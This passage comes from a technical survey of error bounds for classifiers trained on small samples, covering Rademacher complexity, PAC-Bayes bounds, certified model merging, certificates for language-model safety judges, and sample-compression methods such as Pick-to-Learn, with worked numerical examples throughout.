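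Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) prove bounds of this type in *Local Rademacher Complexities*. For a class of VC dimension h and a rule with no training errors, the penalty shrinks like h·ln(n/h)/n, while the ordinary random-label penalty shrinks no faster than 1/√n. But the constants are very large. One distribution-dependent version multiplies the complexity by more than 700. In the version computed only from the data, the confidence terms alone come to 3.85 for 100 cases and δ = 0.05. At that δ, the bound stays above 0.5 until about 770 cases, even if the rule makes no errors and the local complexity is zero.

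In *Global Rademacher Complexity Bounds*, Oneto, Ghio and colleagues (2015) obtain a fast rate for favourable data with smaller constants than earlier fast bounds. They also tighten the result with unlabelled cases, which they can use because the random-label procedure needs no diagnoses. A laboratory with 100 diagnosed patients and 1,000 undiagnosed ones could measure its penalty on all 1,100. In *Fast convergence of extended Rademacher Complexity bounds*, Oneto and colleagues (2015) compare such bounds with the theoretical limit for two-class problems and still find room for improvement.

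### Stating the error of a support vector machine

The 2010 experiment by Anguita, Ghio and Ridella used 784-pixel images of handwritten zeros and ones from the MNIST collection. They trained linear support vector machines on 20 to 300 images, measured the loss on the rest of the 13,074, and repeated this 30 times for each size. They estimated this loss as the training loss plus the maximal discrepancy, averaged over 30 random splits into halves. They left out the confidence term because it is the same for every method at a given sample size. The fourth column of the table adds it for δ = 0.05.

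| Training images | Loss on the other images | Estimate without confidence term | Full upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.130 | 0.325 | 1.24 |
| 50 | 0.082 | 0.222 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.175 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.044 | 0.145 | 0.43 |
| 300 | 0.040 | 0.129 | 0.36 |

The estimate is two and a half to just over three times the measured loss, and at every size the omitted term is larger than the estimate. The figures are soft losses, which count a case on the boundary as half an error. A misclassified case may add as little as 0.5, so the true error is only guaranteed to be at most twice the limit. With 300 images, twice the limit is 0.73, which is vacuous.

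Hold-out testing does far better on these digits. In the 2011 comparison of the two penalties, linear classifiers trained on 100 of the images mislabelled about 0.5% of the others. A classifier with that error rate would make no errors on 40 held-out images about 82% of the time, and the exact binomial limit on the error rate would then be 0.07.

### Choosing between support vector machines

A penalty can help rank classifiers even if it is useless for bounding their error. The user of a support vector machine must choose settings such as how large its weights may be. The confidence term is the same for every setting, so it does not affect which setting has the lowest bound. Choosing between settings requires only a penalty that rises and falls with the actual overfitting.

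The laboratory must know exactly which set of classifiers each setting allows. The usual support vector machine penalises large weights, so their size depends on the data. Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2011), in *In-sample Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, instead set a fixed maximum length for the weight vector, known as Ivanov regularisation, and show that standard solvers can still train the classifier.

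The 2011 comparison used the penalties in this way on 10 to 100 training cases. On the digits, maximal discrepancy gave slightly lower test errors than random labels. On images of pedestrians and other street scenes, where the classes overlap, random labels gave lower errors, with 24.6% against 25.7% at 100 cases. Both differences match the pattern in the four-rule problem. Anguita and colleagues also tried splitting the data into two halves that were as alike as possible, instead of at random. This split lowered the test error to about 20.6% with 100 pedestrian cases, but raised it from 24.9% to 28.6% with 10. It is a heuristic without a guarantee, because the theorems need random halves or random labels. Two halves chosen to be alike will show little discrepancy for most classes of rules.

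The evidence favouring these penalties over cross-validation comes from data with far more features than cases. *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines* (Anguita, Ghio and colleagues, 2010) reports that careful use of the theory can choose better settings than hold-out methods on such data. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Model Selection and Error Estimation* (Anguita, Ghio and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar result on simulated and real data, and its approach can outperform cross-validation, leave-one-out and the bootstrap on gene-expression measurements. *Rademacher Complexity and Structural Risk Minimization* (Oneto, Anguita and colleagues, 2012) also reports better classifiers on human gene-expression data, using a trimmed hinge loss. All these comparisons come from one research group at the University of Genoa, and they concern which classifier to pick.

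In *Local Rademacher Complexity Machine*, the same group (Oneto, Ridella and Anguita) later built the local idea into training by adding a term to the support vector machine that rewards getting random labels wrong. They tested it on 13 gene-expression data sets with 44 to 203 cases and 2,000 to 28,032 features, using five random splits into training and test cases. The new method made fewer test errors on ten data sets, tied on two and lost on one. The largest gain was on lung cancer, where the average number of errors fell from 14.4 to 10.1. They chose the settings for both methods by ten-fold cross-validation, so the experiment supports the new training method but not the use of a bound in place of cross-validation.

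A laboratory that chooses a setting by its penalty and then reports the limit for that setting has to divide δ among all the settings it compared. With ten settings, this raises the confidence term at 100 cases from 0.407 to 0.519. The guarantee for the choice itself is also loose. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the selected rule is, on average, as good as the best trade-off between fit and penalty to within an allowance that includes a term of 2.77/√n, or 0.28 for 100 cases.

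## PAC-Bayes bounds for classifiers drawn from a distribution

The VC and random-label penalties are the same for every straight line, even if a laboratory expects some lines to be better than others before it sees any data. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") have a smaller penalty for classifiers that stay close to an expectation the laboratory wrote down in advance. David McAllester published early versions in 1999. In the running example, such a bound can lower the limit from 0.49, the best VC result, to about 0.42, but it applies to a classifier that picks a line at random for every new patient.

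### Unequal shares of δ

The idea starts from the union bound with unequal shares of δ. Before seeing the data, the laboratory gives each rule f a weight P(f), with all the weights adding up to 1, and lets that rule's limit fail with probability P(f) · δ. Theorists call this the Occam bound, because a laboratory that gives simple rules large weights gets tight limits for them. Foong and colleagues state one version that puts P(f) · δ into the exact binomial formula, and a looser one based on the Chernoff limit:

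kl(r(f), R(f)) ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where r(f) and R(f) are the training error and true error of rule f.

A rule with weight 1/148 has ln(1/P(f)) = 5. If it makes 20 errors in 100 cases, the Chernoff version gives a limit of 0.386 and the exact version gives 0.362. A rule with half the total weight would have an exact limit of 0.292, close to the 0.277 for a rule fixed in advance.

The set of classifiers can be infinite, but it must be countable. The lines in a plane are uncountable, and a continuous distribution P over them gives each line f zero probability, so ln(1/P(f)) is infinite and the bound is useless.

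### Priors, posteriors and the distance between them

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by bounding the average error of many rules. The laboratory first fixes a prior P, a distribution over all the rules in the class, without looking at the data. After training, it chooses a posterior Q, a distribution over the same rules that puts most of its weight on those that fit well. The Gibbs classifier draws a new rule from Q for each new case and gives that rule's answer. Its training error r(Q) and true error R(Q) are the averages of r(f) and R(f) over rules drawn from Q.

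The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior,

KL(Q‖P) = average over f drawn from Q of ln(Q(f)/P(f)),

where Q(f) and P(f) are densities if the class is a continuum. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as Q concentrates on rules that P made unlikely. If Q is simply P restricted to a set of rules that had a share v of the prior weight, then KL = ln(1/v). A KL of 5 therefore corresponds to picking out 1/148 of the prior.

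The theorem takes its vocabulary from Bayesian statistics, but the bound holds even if the prior is wrong, although a poor prior makes it loose.

### The theorem and its proof

With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

The proof has four steps.

1. **Change of measure.** For any function φ of the rule, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^φ under P. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives a short proof. The difference between the two sides is itself a KL divergence, from the prior reweighted by e^φ to Q, and a KL divergence is never negative. Here φ(f) is n · kl(r(f), R(f)).
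2. **Markov's inequality.** Let M be the prior average of e^(n · kl(r(f), R(f))). M depends on the sample but not on Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most 1/δ times its own average over samples. This single event covers every posterior, so the laboratory can choose Q however it likes.
3. **The average over samples.** Since the prior does not depend on the data, we can average over samples for one fixed rule at a time. The number of errors k of a fixed rule is binomial. When we multiply the probability of k errors by e^(n · kl(k/n, R)), the true error R cancels and leaves C(n, k)(k/n)ᵏ(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The sum of these terms over k depends only on n.
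4. **Jensen's inequality.** The value of a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values. Since kl is convex, kl(r(Q), R(Q)) is at most the average of kl(r(f), R(f)) under Q, which the first three steps have already limited.

The 2√n in the theorem is an upper bound on the sum in step 3. In *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, Maurer proved this bound for n ≥ 8, which halved the logarithmic term in earlier versions. He also proved that the sum is at least √n, so this method of proof cannot remove the logarithmic term. At n = 100 the sum is about 13.2, compared with 20 in the formula.

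### Three forms of the bound

Suppose the laboratory's posterior has an average training error of 0.20 and a KL of 5. The right-hand side is (5 + 5.99)/100 = 0.110, and the largest true error with kl(0.20, R) ≤ 0.110 is 0.42. The square-root form loosens kl in the same way as Hoeffding's formula:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

It gives 0.43.

Catoni's form, published in 2007, replaces kl in the proof with another convex function, which has an adjustable number β > 0. For this function the average in step 3 is exactly 1, so the term ln(2√n) disappears:

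R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−β · r(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−β)).

The laboratory has to choose β before it sees the data. With β = 1 the limit is 0.39, close to the best possible, but β = 0.5 would have given 0.42 and β = 2 would have given 0.44. The laboratory could instead divide δ among ten values of β and use the one that gives the lowest limit. If 1 is among them, the limit is at most 0.41.

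The table shows how each limit changes with the KL for 20 errors in 100 cases. The two Occam rows apply to a single rule from a list and use ln(1/P(f)) in place of the KL.

| Bound | KL = 0 | KL = 5 | KL = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root form | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| kl form | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Catoni's form, β = 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Occam, Chernoff version | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Occam, exact binomial | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

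The kl form of the bound stays below 0.5 when the KL divergence is under 13.3, and below the VC limit of 0.49 when the divergence is under about 12.

The square-root form is much looser than the kl form when training errors are rare. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, points out that its penalty shrinks like 1/√n, while better forms reach 1/n if the posterior makes no training errors. With a KL of 5 and no errors on 100 cases, the kl form gives 0.104 and the square-root form 0.234. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, derived two new closed formulas for cases with few training errors. One of them, r + K + √(2rK) with K the right-hand side of the kl form, gives 0.110 in the same example. At a training error of 0.20 it gives 0.52, which is worse than the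 square-root form. A laboratory that can solve the kl equation by computer has no reason to use either new formula as its final limit, but they are more useful as training objectives.

### Gaussian weights for a linear rule

To use the bound, the laboratory needs distributions whose KL it can calculate. Normal (Gaussian) distributions over the weights of a linear rule are the usual choice. If each of d weights has standard deviation s₀ in the prior and s in the posterior, and the centres of the two distributions are a distance D apart, then

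KL = ½ · [D²/s₀² + d · (s²/s₀² − 1 − ln(s²/s₀²))].

With equal standard deviations the second part is zero and KL = D²/(2s₀²), whatever the number of features.

If the prior is centred at zero with s₀ = 1, and the posterior has the same spread but is centred at μ·w, where w is the trained line's weight vector scaled to length 1, then the KL is μ²/2. A rule drawn from this posterior mislabels a case with features x and label y with probability Φ(−μ·m), where m = y(w·x)/|x| is the margin divided by the length of x, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A constant feature equal to 1 handles the offset. A large μ makes the drawn lines resemble the trained one, which lowers the Gibbs training error but raises the KL.

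The next table uses the running example with invented margins, m = 0.5 for the 80 correct cases and −0.5 for the 20 errors.

| μ | KL | Gibbs training error | Upper limit, kl form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 3.16 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Because the bound holds for every posterior at once, the laboratory can try all values of μ and report the lowest limit. If the line had made no errors and every case had m = 0.5, the lowest limit would be about 0.19. The margin bound from Rademacher complexity gave 3.3 for the same situation.

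Minimising the bound differs from Bayesian updating. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, studied posteriors that minimise n times a measure of training error plus λ times the KL. At λ = 1 the result is an empirical Bayes posterior, in which the data also determine the noise level. This posterior can overfit however large the sample is. If some posterior near the prior has a true error of 0.20, the λ = 1 posterior ends up with an error of 0.39 in the worst case. Ruling this out requires λ to grow with the sample, ideally at roughly the rate of √n, and the PAC-Bayes penalty has this effect.

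### Priors built from part of the data

The KL is large when the prior is vague, and a prior centred at zero is very vague. To reduce the KL, the laboratory splits its cases into two groups and trains a data-dependent prior on the first. It applies the bound to the second group only, so the training error and n refer to that group. The posterior may depend on all the cases, and the proof still holds because the prior is independent of the second group.

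Using some of the cases to choose the prior leaves a smaller n for the bound. Suppose a prior fixed without data gives a KL of 10 and a limit of 0.47. If the laboratory uses 50 of its 100 cases to choose the prior and the training error stays at 0.20, the KL has to fall below 2.4 for the limit to improve. If the original KL was under 5.3, this split cannot improve the limit at the same training error, even if the new KL is zero. The laboratory must also fix the size of the split beforehand or divide δ among the splits it tries.

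Foong and colleagues report that other researchers have found data-dependent priors can give tighter expected bounds than the best prior chosen without data, and are sometimes the only way to get a non-vacuous bound. But García-Pérez and colleagues observe that on harder image tasks the posterior hardly moves away from such a prior, so the procedure is effectively a train–test split. It then also gives a looser bound than a standard test-set calculation. With 10 errors on the 50 remaining cases and a KL of zero, the kl form gives 0.42, while the exact binomial limit is 0.32.

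### From the Gibbs classifier to one fixed rule

A Gibbs classifier may give different answers when run twice on the same patient, which few laboratories want in a diagnostic test. With the Gaussian posterior above, the bound can be extended to the trained line itself. If that line mislabels a case, at least half of the lines drawn from the posterior mislabel it too, because the posterior is symmetric around the trained line. The trained line's true error is therefore at most twice that of the Gibbs classifier. In the running example, this raises the bound from 0.42 to 0.84, which is vacuous. In the case with no errors and wide margins, it raises the bound from 0.19 to 0.38.

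The fixed rule is usually better than the Gibbs classifier, so doubling is a pessimistic correction. García-Pérez and colleagues trained a small neural network on handwritten digits. On test images, the Gibbs classifier mislabelled 16.3%, the network with the average weights 9.6%, and an ensemble of drawn networks 9.3%. The certificate, or computed upper limit on the error, was 33.5%, and it applied only to the Gibbs classifier, the worst of the three. Changes to the training objective lowered the best certificate to about 31.5%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs in ten classes, their best certificate was 73.8%, where guessing has an error of 90%. Both image sets have tens of thousands of training cases, so these results show that a neural network with many weights is hard to certify even with plenty of data.

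The other way to cover a fixed rule is to use a posterior that puts all its probability on that rule. The KL is then ln(1/P(f)), so the rule has to come from a list of rules with nonzero prior probability. A laboratory could round each of seven weights to one of 20 values and give every combination equal prior probability, but the KL would then be 7 · ln 20 ≈ 21, which is too large for a useful bound with 100 cases.

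### How tight the bound can get

Foong and colleagues asked how much a cleverer choice of convex function could improve the bound. The proof above works for any convex function Δ of the training error and the true error, not only kl, and the term ln(2√n) then becomes the logarithm of whatever average appears in step 3. They proved that this freedom has a ceiling. For any Δ chosen before the data, the expected limit is at least the expected value of the expression one gets by solving

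kl(r(Q), R) = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / n,

which is the kl form without its ln(2√n) term. In the running example this expression equals 0.386, so the theorem leaves little room below the 0.42 of the kl form.

No choice of Δ gives a tighter bound than the equation above, because any gain from Δ also raises the average in step 3. For every Δ there is a constant A such that Δ never exceeds kl + A. The logarithm of the average in step 3, divided by n, is at least A, so the constant cancels and the bound is no tighter.

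It is less clear whether any Δ reaches the ceiling. Foong and colleagues represented Δ by a small neural network, constrained to be convex, and trained it to minimise the average limit for 30 cases. In the two settings where the training error and KL varied at random, the learned function came close to the ceiling. In one of them it beat both kl and the best single value of β in Catoni's form.

If the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero and the bound becomes the Chernoff test-set bound. This is looser than the exact binomial limit, so no bound of this generic form can reduce to that limit. Foong and colleagues found the same disadvantage when they compared optimised bounds on samples of 30 and 60 cases.

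They left two problems open:

- Does some Δ always attain the ceiling? If so, the kl form would hold without ln(2√n), a question that John Langford had already raised in 2002.
- Is there a PAC-Bayes bound that reduces to the exact binomial limit when the posterior equals the prior?

Later work suggests that neither question has a general answer yet. In *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (July 2025) still treated removing the logarithmic term as an open problem. They removed it for a single rule chosen from a finite list with equal weights. With 50 rules, 100 cases and δ = 0.025, this lowers the right-hand side from 0.106 to 0.076. But in this case their bound is the Occam bound, which already follows from the union bound. For unequal weights, their penalty depends on the smallest weight in the list. Their bound is also a kl bound, so it does not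 reach the binomial limit.

Certificates published in November 2026 still contain such a term. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses a version of Catoni's form that holds for every β at once. This adds a term of ln(2 + √(2n)), which is 2.78 for 100 cases, compared with 3.00 for ln(2√n).

The ceiling doesn't apply to bounds that use something other than the KL or that use more information than the average training error. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) mostly replaces the KL with another divergence, and its bound holds for all sample sizes at once. However, for 100 cases and δ = 0.05, the terms that do not depend on the posterior add up to about 17, compared with 6 in the kl form. At this sample size, they would probably outweigh any gain from the new divergence.

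### Model merging with 100 examples

A low KL is easiest to get when training adjusts only a few numbers. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (Kim, Gouk and colleagues, 2025) applies PAC-Bayes bounds to model merging, which builds a new network as a weighted average of existing ones. The existing networks may have millions of weights, but the method learns only the mixing weights.

One experiment merged seven versions of an image model with about 88 million parameters, each trained on a different task, and used 100 labelled images from a new task to choose the mixing weights. The prior was centred on equal weights, and each mixing weight had a variance of 0.05 in both prior and posterior. By the Gaussian formula, the KL divergence is then ten times the squared distance between the two centres. If all seven mixing weights moved by 0.1, the KL divergence would be only 0.7.

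On handwritten digits, a method that learns one weight per network had a test error of 13.5% and a certified limit of 36.0%. The printed limits imply δ = 0.025 and, in this case, a KL of about 6.7. A more flexible method learns separate weights for every layer of every network. For three kinds of training, each cell of the table gives this method's test error followed by its certified limit.

| Image task | Ordinary training | Training to minimise the bound | The same, with a prior from half of the data |
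|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.113 / 1.000 | 0.343 / 0.532 | 0.117 / 0.309 |
| Satellite images | 0.292 / 1.000 | 0.471 / 0.744 | 0.333 / 0.483 |
| House numbers | 0.288 / 1.000 | 0.573 / 0.754 | 0.309 / 0.594 |
| Traffic signs | 0.535 / 1.000 | 0.653 / 0.819 | 0.549 / 0.861 |
| Textures | 0.565 / 1.000 | 0.583 / 0.663 | 0.567 / 0.755 |

Ordinary training gave the most accurate classifiers but vacuous bounds. Training to minimise the bound made it informative on every task, but the classifiers were less accurate because the penalty kept them near the prior. The data-dependent prior restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. It also lowered the bound on the first three tasks but raised it on the two hardest.

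These certificates have two weaknesses. First, the Gibbs training error has no exact formula for such networks, so Kim and colleagues estimated it by drawing networks from the posterior, originally ten of them. A guarantee has to allow for sampling error, and with a 1% failure probability, Hoeffding's formula adds 0.48 for ten draws and 0.05 for 1,000. The draws varied little in practice, and in a rerun with 1,000 draws all five limits stayed informative even with the 0.05 added. Second, the main results cover only the five of eight image tasks on which merging worked.

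Kim and colleagues also merged variants of Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, for 15 reasoning tasks with 100 examples each. The merged model had a lower certified limit than the original on every task. On a sarcasm task, its limit was 0.603 and its test error was 0.392, while the original's limit was 0.829.

That comparison is unfair to the original model, which was not fitted to the examples and so qualifies for a plain test-set bound. On the task of evaluating logical expressions, the original model made 19 errors in 100, which gives an exact binomial upper limit of 0.281. Kim and colleagues list 0.379 for it and 0.368 for the adapted model. With the exact limit, the original model has the better guarantee on this task and two others. On the other 12, adaptation lowered the error enough that the adapted model still has the better guarantee.

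### Short descriptions and language-model judges

Lamb and colleagues certified fixed rules instead of Gibbs classifiers. The rules are language models that judge whether another model's output is safe. To build one, Lamb and colleagues train a small adjustment to an existing safety model and store that adjustment in as few bits as possible. The prior roughly halves a rule's weight for each extra bit in its description. The posterior puts all its weight on the trained rule, so each bit adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the KL. The original model adds nothing, because its weights were fixed beforehand. This is valid only if its developers did not train it on the labelled examples used to compute the bound. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no such overlap.

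For a judge with 32 layers, storing one two-bit number per layer takes 64 bits. The usual storage format also needs a 16-bit scale for each layer, which adds 512 bits. Sharing one scale across all layers shortens the description from 576 bits to 80. With 792 labelled cases and a training error of 0.15, this change alone would lower the upper bound on the true error from about 0.65 to 0.34.

They tested five judges on four collections of examples. The results for the two small collections, with δ = 0.05, are:

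| | 792 cases | 1,344 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Certified limit, shortest descriptions | 0.360 to 0.395 | 0.258 to 0.305 |
| Test error, same judges | 0.143 to 0.204 | 0.134 to 0.202 |
| Test error, ordinary adjustment | 0.087 to 0.112 | 0.080 to 0.116 |

Ordinary LoRA adjustment takes hundreds of thousands of bits or more to describe, and its certified limit was 1 every time. The judges with short descriptions had limits well below 0.5 but made more mistakes, in several cases about twice as many. A user has to decide whether the guarantee is worth the loss of accuracy.

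Each posterior contains a single rule from a list, so the Occam bound also applies. It has no logarithmic term in n and could give slightly tighter limits. For the 80-bit example above, the Chernoff version would lower the limit by less than 0.01, and the exact binomial version by a little more.

Even descriptions this short are too long for the laboratory in the running example. With 100 cases and 20 errors, the Chernoff version of the Occam bound is below 0.5 only if the whole description is at most 23 bits long.

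Lamb and colleagues also compared their PAC-Bayes bounds with Chernoff bounds computed from held-out cases. When they held out very few cases, the PAC-Bayes bounds were tighter, by up to 0.27 on the smallest collection. Holding out about 10% of the cases, or about 80 of the 792, was enough to make the held-out bound tighter on both small collections.

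## Bounds from few decisive examples and from stable training

A rule determined by a few training cases can be described briefly by naming those cases. Naming 3 cases out of 100 takes about 17 bits. This is within the laboratory's limit of 23 bits, and it doesn't depend on how many decimal places the measurements have. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced this idea, called sample compression, in 1986.

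### The compression bound

A compression scheme picks k of the n training cases and rebuilds the classifier from those k alone, using a procedure fixed in advance. For example, the laboratory could fit the widest-margin line to every group of three cases that contains both classes, and keep the line that makes the fewest errors on the other 97.

Take one group, say cases 4, 17 and 60. Their line does not depend on the other 97 cases, so those cases are a genuine test set for it, and the exact binomial limit applies. Because the laboratory compared many groups, it needs a union bound over all C(100, 3) = 161,700 of them. Each group's limit may then fail with probability 0.05/161,700, or 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. If the chosen line mislabels 20 of the other 97 cases, the limit on its true error is 0.45. If it mislabels none, the limit has a simple form,

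R ≤ 1 − (δ / C(n, k))^(1/(n − k)),

which gives 0.14.

A laboratory that does not fix k beforehand must also divide δ among its possible values. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, quote a bound that divides δ this way and replaces the binomial tail with a square-root formula. It gives 0.54 for the 20 errors, which is vacuous for balanced classes.

Straight lines need fewer than three cases. The laboratory can slide any line until it touches a case, then turn it around that case until it touches a second, without any other case changing sides. Two cases and one bit for which side is labelled "patient" therefore describe the moved line. That gives 2 × C(100, 2) = 9,900 possible rules, almost the same as the 9,902 labellings in Cover's count. With at most 20 errors on the other 98 cases, the limit is 0.42.

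This is lower than both the 0.49 from tail inversion and the 0.45 from the unproved 2019 brain-imaging formula, and it needs no ghost sample. Compression justifies nearly the same count, because each rule depends on only two cases. The guarantee covers the moved line, so the laboratory has to use that line on new patients. With ten features, ten cases and one bit of information determine the boundary, and a rule with no errors on the other 90 cases has a limit of 0.32, compared with 0.69 for Vapnik's penalty alone.

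### Gene expression and bacterial genomes

Compression bounds suit data with many features because they can include an explicit penalty for searching through those features. In *Feature Selection with Conjunctions of Decision Stumps and Learning from Microarray Data*, Shah, Marchand and Corbeil (2010) built classifiers from a few thresholds on single genes, joined by "and" or "or". One version takes its thresholds from training cases. They report tight guarantees and accuracy competitive with established methods, using far fewer genes.

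A simplified version of the calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose the laboratory measures 2,000 genes in its 100 patients and picks one gene, a direction and one patient's value as the threshold, which gives 400,000 possible rules. If the chosen rule makes no errors on the other 99 patients, the limit on its error rate is 0.15. With two genes, the limit is 0.25. Both limits account for the search over all 2,000 genes, whereas the brain-imaging studies did not account for this kind of search.

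*Predictive computational phenotyping and biomarker discovery using reference-free genome comparisons* applies the idea to bacterial genomes, where each feature is the presence or absence of a short DNA sequence. Its bound includes a penalty for locating each sequence the classifier uses within a training genome, so it does not depend on the total number of features.

Drouin, Letarte and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable genotype-to-phenotype classifiers with performance guarantees*, used compression bounds instead of cross-validation to choose settings and prune rules. This let them train on all the training genomes and saved a great deal of computing time. They predicted antibiotic resistance on 107 data sets, and 95% of the models had above 80% accuracy on held-out genomes. On one data set, with only 134 *Enterococcus faecium* genomes and more than 10 million features, a single rule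 predicted vancomycin resistance without error on the held-out genomes. The earlier paper's formula gives such a rule an error bound of about 0.23 if it fits 107 training genomes perfectly, assuming a genome of 3 million DNA letters.

### Schemes that do not change their mind

The union bound treats the 161,700 groups as separate chances to fail. A smaller penalty applies to preferent schemes, which pick the same k cases again if the laboratory deletes any of the others. Support vector machines are preferent because their boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the cases on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. The search over all groups of three is not preferent, since deleting a few cases can change which group's line makes the fewest errors.

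Campi and Garatti derived the sharpest bound for preferent schemes in 2023, and *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) gives a much shorter proof. The bound is on the probability that adding one new case to the selected ones would change the selection. For a support vector machine, every new case that the rule mislabels would change it, so the true error is no larger than this probability.

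Let ε be the limit for k selected cases. A selection is bad if its probability of change exceeds ε. Let p(k, m) be the probability that the scheme, run on the first m cases, selects exactly the first k and that this selection is bad.

1. The scheme selects only one group, and all groups of size k are equally likely. For each m, the sum of C(m, k) · p(k, m) over k is therefore at most 1.
2. If the scheme selects the first k cases out of m + 1, preference means that it also selected them out of the first m, and that case m + 1 did not change the selection. For a bad selection this last event has probability below 1 − ε, so p(k, m + 1) ≤ (1 − ε) · p(k, m).
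3. Adding up step 1 over m = 0, …, n − 1 gives a total of at most n. Step 2 expresses every term through p(k, n), and the right choice of ε for each k turns the total into n/δ times the probability of a bad selection from all n cases. That probability is therefore at most δ.

The right choice of ε solves

n · ε · P(X = k) / P(X > k) = δ,

where X is the number of errors in n independent cases with error rate ε. The next table compares the two bounds for n = 100 and δ = 0.05, when the rule handles all the other cases correctly.

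| Decisive cases k | Any scheme, k fixed beforehand | Preferent scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The preferent bound also holds for all values of k at once. If the rule makes errors outside the selected group, Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, add them to k, so that 8 selected cases and 3 further errors count as 11. In a support vector machine, misclassified cases are support vectors, so k already includes them. At n = 100, the bound on the machine's error rate stays below 0.5 as long as it has no more than 35 support vectors, so a machine with 20 errors can have only 15 others.

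Paccagnan and Tirlea show that this limit is tight by constructing a preferent scheme on uniformly distributed numbers for which it fails with probability arbitrarily close to δ. The limit exceeds k/n by a margin that can shrink as slowly as √(ln n / n), and Garatti and Campi prove that a margin of order 1/√n is enough. The two results are compatible because another formula may be lower for some values of k and higher for others. Garatti and Campi's theorem gives the rate without a numerical constant, so it does not change the limits for 100 cases. They also prove that, for δ below 0.5, no valid limit that depends on the data only through k can be lower than k/n.

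### Pick-to-Learn

Most training methods use every case and compress nothing. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, wrap any such method in a loop that makes it a preferent scheme:

1. Start with an initial classifier and an empty training list.
2. Find the case outside the list that the current classifier handles worst.
3. If the classifier handles even that case well enough, stop.
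4. Otherwise add the case to the list, retrain on the list, and return to step 2.

For classification, "well enough" means the classifier gives the right label. k is the number of cases on the final list. A good initial classifier keeps the list short, and the laboratory can train one on part of its data if it leaves that part out of n.

Paccagnan and colleagues compared the method with an exact binomial test-set bound and a PAC-Bayes bound at δ = 0.035. In the first task, a neural network sorted handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, and the researchers averaged results over 60 separate sets of 1,000 images. The second task was a regression problem with 200 cases, where a prediction counted as an error if it was off by more than 0.1. The table shows each method at its best split of the data.

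| Task | Method | Upper limit | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1,000 cases | Pick-to-Learn | 0.143 | 0.072 |
| | Test set | 0.129 | 0.079 |
| | PAC-Bayes | 0.177 | 0.088 |
| Regression, 200 cases | Pick-to-Learn | 0.172 | 0.064 |
| | Test set | 0.250 | 0.173 |

On the digits, the test set gave the lower limit on error, but Pick-to-Learn gave the better classifier, about as accurate as one trained on all 1,000 images. On the regression problem, Pick-to-Learn gave both the lower limit and the better model. Part of that gap probably arose because Pick-to-Learn's loop steered training towards the 0.1 tolerance, while ordinary training did not aim at it directly, as Paccagnan and colleagues acknowledge. The best train-test split was the one that did best on average over many data sets, which a single laboratory could not know when choosing its own.

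*Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) extends compression bounds to losses other than error counts. It also points out that the original method runs until no errors remain outside the list. When the classes overlap, the list can grow until the bound is useless. *Pick-to-Learn and Self-Certified Gaussian Process Approximations* (Marks and Paccagnan, 2025) introduces early stopping with a matching bound and reports results that compare favourably with test-set and PAC-Bayes bounds on several real data sets. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) applies the method to engineering, where it certifies a region that should contain the final state of an oscillating system.

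Suppose the laboratory decides beforehand to stop after three cases, and the resulting line makes 20 errors on the rest. Then k is 23 and the limit is 0.37, the lowest valid train-set limit so far for a fixed line with 20 errors. The closed formula that Garatti and Campi quote for the same bound gives 0.996, so the laboratory has to solve the equation. It may be difficult to get as few as 20 errors from three cases, because the loop picks the cases handled worst. When the classes overlap, these are often outliers, and a line built from outliers tends to classify poorly.

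### Stable training

For a preferent scheme, deleting a case outside the selected group leaves the classifier unchanged. Leave-one-out errors can therefore occur only on the k selected cases, so their rate is at most k/n. Algorithmic stability generalises this by allowing the classifier to change slightly when one case changes.

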